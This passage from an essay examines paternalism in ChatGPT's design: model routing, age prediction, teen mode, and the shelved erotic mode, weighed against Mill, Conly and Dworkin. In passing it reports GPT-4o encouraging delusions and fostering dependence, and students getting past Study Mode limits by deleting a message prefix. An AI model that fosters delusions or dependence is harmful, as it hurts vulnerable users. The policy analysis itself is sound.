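A better design could ask for consent in advance. When users pick a model that does poorly in crises, the company could ask whether it may switch them to a different one if they seem to be in danger. They would be deciding before a crisis, much as people write medical directives while healthy. The company could preset the answer to "yes" and let users change it. Some of those who said no would later be in real danger, and the company would have to choose between breaking its promise and leaving them with the weaker model. It could make such cases rarer by reserving the right to switch models when a user explicitly states suicidal intent, and by telling users this when it asks for consent.

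### The case for going further

The philosopher Sarah Conly gives much less weight to respect for choice. In *Against Autonomy* (2012), she argues that people predictably choose badly even by the standard of their own goals, that nudges often fail, and that governments should sometimes simply forbid the harmful option. One of her examples is smoking. Most smokers want a long and healthy life, so a ban would serve their goals better than the freedom to smoke does. She requires that any such measure serve people's own long-term goals, that it work, that it do more good than harm, and that there be no more efficient way to get the same result.

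If GPT-4o made its most devoted users lonelier, Conly's argument could justify taking it away from all of them, including those who had thought carefully about keeping it. But her conditions are hard to meet here. The evidence that replacement models help concerns the quality of their replies, and nobody has shown that people did better afterward. OpenAI also had a gentler method, which was to improve its default model. When it did this in October 2025, the share of acceptable answers on its tests for conversations showing an intent to self-harm rose from 87% to 93%. The update overrode nobody's choice, but it didn't help people who had picked GPT-4o.

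Mill would object that companies know too little to judge what is good for their users. He thought that individuals usually understand their own circumstances far better than anyone who would interfere, and OpenAI's router had only the conversation as evidence. He also valued variety in how people live, which a single company could reduce by deciding how a chatbot may talk about sadness with hundreds of millions of people. Dworkin points out in *Paternalism* that Mill's arguments about what usually works best can create a presumption against interference but not an absolute ban, so good evidence about a particular danger could still outweigh them.

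OpenAI's interference is also less oppressive than a government's, because the nurse can open another chatbot more easily than a citizen can leave a state. But users have no vote on the router, whereas citizens can vote out a government. OpenAI also gains from avoiding lawsuits over its users' deaths, so its reasons are unlikely to be purely paternalistic. Platformer argued after the GPT-5 launch that AI companies should give users control where they can and transparency where they can't. This is a sensible minimum when outsiders can't check a company's motives.

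### Minors

Mill excluded children from his principle. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that on his view, the burden of proof is reversed for them, so anyone who objects to protecting a child has to explain why. But it is difficult for ChatGPT to determine which users are children.

OpenAI began rolling out age prediction on its consumer plans in January 2026. According to OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026), a model estimates whether an account belongs to someone under 18 from the user's stated age, how long the account has existed, and when and how the person uses it. If the estimate is uncertain, the system applies the safer experience, which since August has been ChatGPT for Teens. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) explains that the system places people there automatically if they give an age between 13 and 17 or if it estimates that they are under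 18.

Teen mode combines restrictions with nudges. It limits graphic violence and sexual, romantic or violent role-play, and teenagers can't turn off the setting that reduces sensitive content. Parents who link their account can set quiet hours and receive some safety alerts, but can't read the conversations. Study Mode, which offers hints instead of answers, is only a nudge. The Youth AI Safety Institute found that students could select "Show me the answer", or bypass study hours set by their parents by deleting a short prefix from the message.

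The system misclassifies both minors and adults. The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*, summarizing a Wall Street Journal report, says that the system at times classified about 12% of minors as adults. With roughly 100 million users under 18 each week, that would leave about 12 million young people without the protections. OpenAI doesn't appear to have published the share of adults the system classifies as minors.

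Suppose that 10,000 of 100,000 users are under 18, and that the system misses 12% of them. It puts the other 8,800 into teen mode. If it also misclassifies 2% of the 90,000 adults, it adds 1,800 adults, and 83% of the people in teen mode are minors. If it misclassifies 10% of adults, only about half are minors. That is still far higher than the assumed 12% of users flagged for distress who are actually in distress, because minors are much more common among ChatGPT's users than people in crisis. A restrictive default for suspected minors is therefore easier to justify than emotional routing, even if the two classifiers are equally accurate.

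Adults in teen mode can get out by proving their age. OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT* says they receive an email and a prompt, and an outside company, Persona, checks a live selfie, a government ID or both. Persona deletes the images within seven days, and OpenAI then stops predicting that person's age. Most adults could do this in a few minutes, but TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* reports that many of them minded the extra click less than having to give up more personal details because a chatbot had misjudged their age. Those who refuse, or have no suitable documents, stay in teen mode. Because OpenAI restricts these adults to protect children, it isn't being paternalistic toward them, but they have the same complaint about fairness as the student with the venom project.

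The Youth AI Safety Institute's tests suggest that the system can also be too slow to act. Accounts registered to adults never moved to teen mode over many days, even when the testers wrote that they were 13 and ChatGPT acknowledged it. The system may have had little history to use because the test accounts were new, but a direct statement of age should count for more than the time of day. A teenager who lies about their birth date may never get the protections.

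Some protections are also unreliable for the teenagers who do have them. After the launch, ChatGPT still refused explicit sexual role-play, but it failed to refer the user to help in more than a quarter of the test conversations where the institute thought it should. 송 (2026) reports in *오픈AI 청소년용 챗GPT, 성적 역할극은 막았지만 부모 알림은 거의 울리지 않았다* that OpenAI disputed the institute's testing method, saying a link to a parent's account takes several hours to become active. That might explain some of the missing parental alerts, but it wouldn't explain the missing referrals, which don't depend on a parent. Parents who trust a safeguard that doesn't work may watch less closely than they would without it.

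Even when safeguards work, a rule that suits a 13-year-old may be too strict for a 17-year-old. In *Teen safety, freedom, and privacy*, Altman (2025) wrote that ChatGPT would not discuss suicide with teenagers, even in creative writing. This could stop a 13-year-old from getting dangerous details by asking for a story, but it could also turn away an older student who is writing about a friend's death. Altman also said that OpenAI would try to contact the parents of a minor with suicidal thoughts, and the authorities if it couldn't reach them and harm was imminent. This could save a life, but it could also make matters worse for a teenager whose parents are causing the distress, and fear of it might keep others from confiding in ChatGPT at all. Raising the threshold for intervention with age, and letting teenagers choose which trusted adult to alert, would address part of this objection.

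Some rules for teenagers also protect other people. Rijo (2026) reports in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* that ChatGPT will stop giving teenagers practical details about weapons, even when they show no violent intent. That protects their classmates too, so justifying it would depend less on the teenagers' own interests.

### "Treat our adult users like adults"

In the same post, published on September 16, 2025, Altman wrote that OpenAI internally described its policy on freedom as "Treat our adult users like adults". He said, for example, that ChatGPT should help an adult who wants to write a story that depicts a suicide. Eleven days later, users discovered that ChatGPT was moving their emotional messages to a model they hadn't picked. A novelist writing such a story might have got the promised help, but from a different model and without being told at the time.

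Altman described the exception more openly in October. In a post quoted by Fortune (2025), he wrote that OpenAI was "not the elected moral police of the world", but Futurism quotes him as adding that it would treat users in a mental health crisis very differently from others. A soft paternalist could accept that policy, but in practice the routing wasn't limited to people in crisis.

The same month, Altman announced that verified adults would be able to have erotic conversations with ChatGPT. The Decoder reports that OpenAI's well-being advisers unanimously opposed the plan. They worried that adults would become emotionally dependent and that minors would gain access. OpenAI delayed the feature twice and then shelved it indefinitely, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026). The feature still had no launch date in September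 2026, according to Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026).

It is paternalistic to keep explicit chats from adults because they might become attached, but not to do so because the age check lets children through. OpenAI gave a paternalistic reason when it said it first wanted to study the effects of explicit chats and emotional attachment, according to Android Authority. Still, waiting for evidence before launching a product interferes with users much less than replacing a model they have already chosen. The original plan was also not based purely on respect for adults, since Altman had reportedly suggested that erotic content would increase growth and revenue.

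In *OpenAI built a safer ChatGPT, just not for you*, Elgan (2026) argues that teen mode proves OpenAI could protect adults too and chooses not to, because harm is profitable. Teen mode bars ChatGPT from using romantic language, encouraging emotional dependence or implying that it has feelings. A lonely 40-year-old may need those protections more than a cheerful 16-year-old does. Elgan's argument is weaker for teen mode's other rules, such as its restrictions on violent fiction, because adults would lose a good deal if those applied to everyone. The argument also doesn't establish OpenAI's motive, because a company that respected adults' choices would also set different rules for adults and teenagers.

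A company has reason to protect vulnerable adults from its product's faults even if they are good judges of their own interests. OpenAI trained GPT-4o, has data on how millions of people use it, and earns money from subscribers who can't see how often it fails. A carmaker that repairs faulty brakes isn't being paternalistic toward drivers, even those who never complained. Correcting a model that encourages delusions or misses a suicidal message is the same kind of repair, and few users would say they had chosen the fault.

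This argument doesn't cover every change a company might want to make. A user who likes GPT-4o's warmth has chosen it and doesn't see it as a defect. The company could extend the teenagers' protections against emotional dependence to adults by default, and let any adult turn them off. The nurse who wants to complain to a warm chatbot after a bad shift could then do so, and someone who had never thought about the setting would start with the more careful version.
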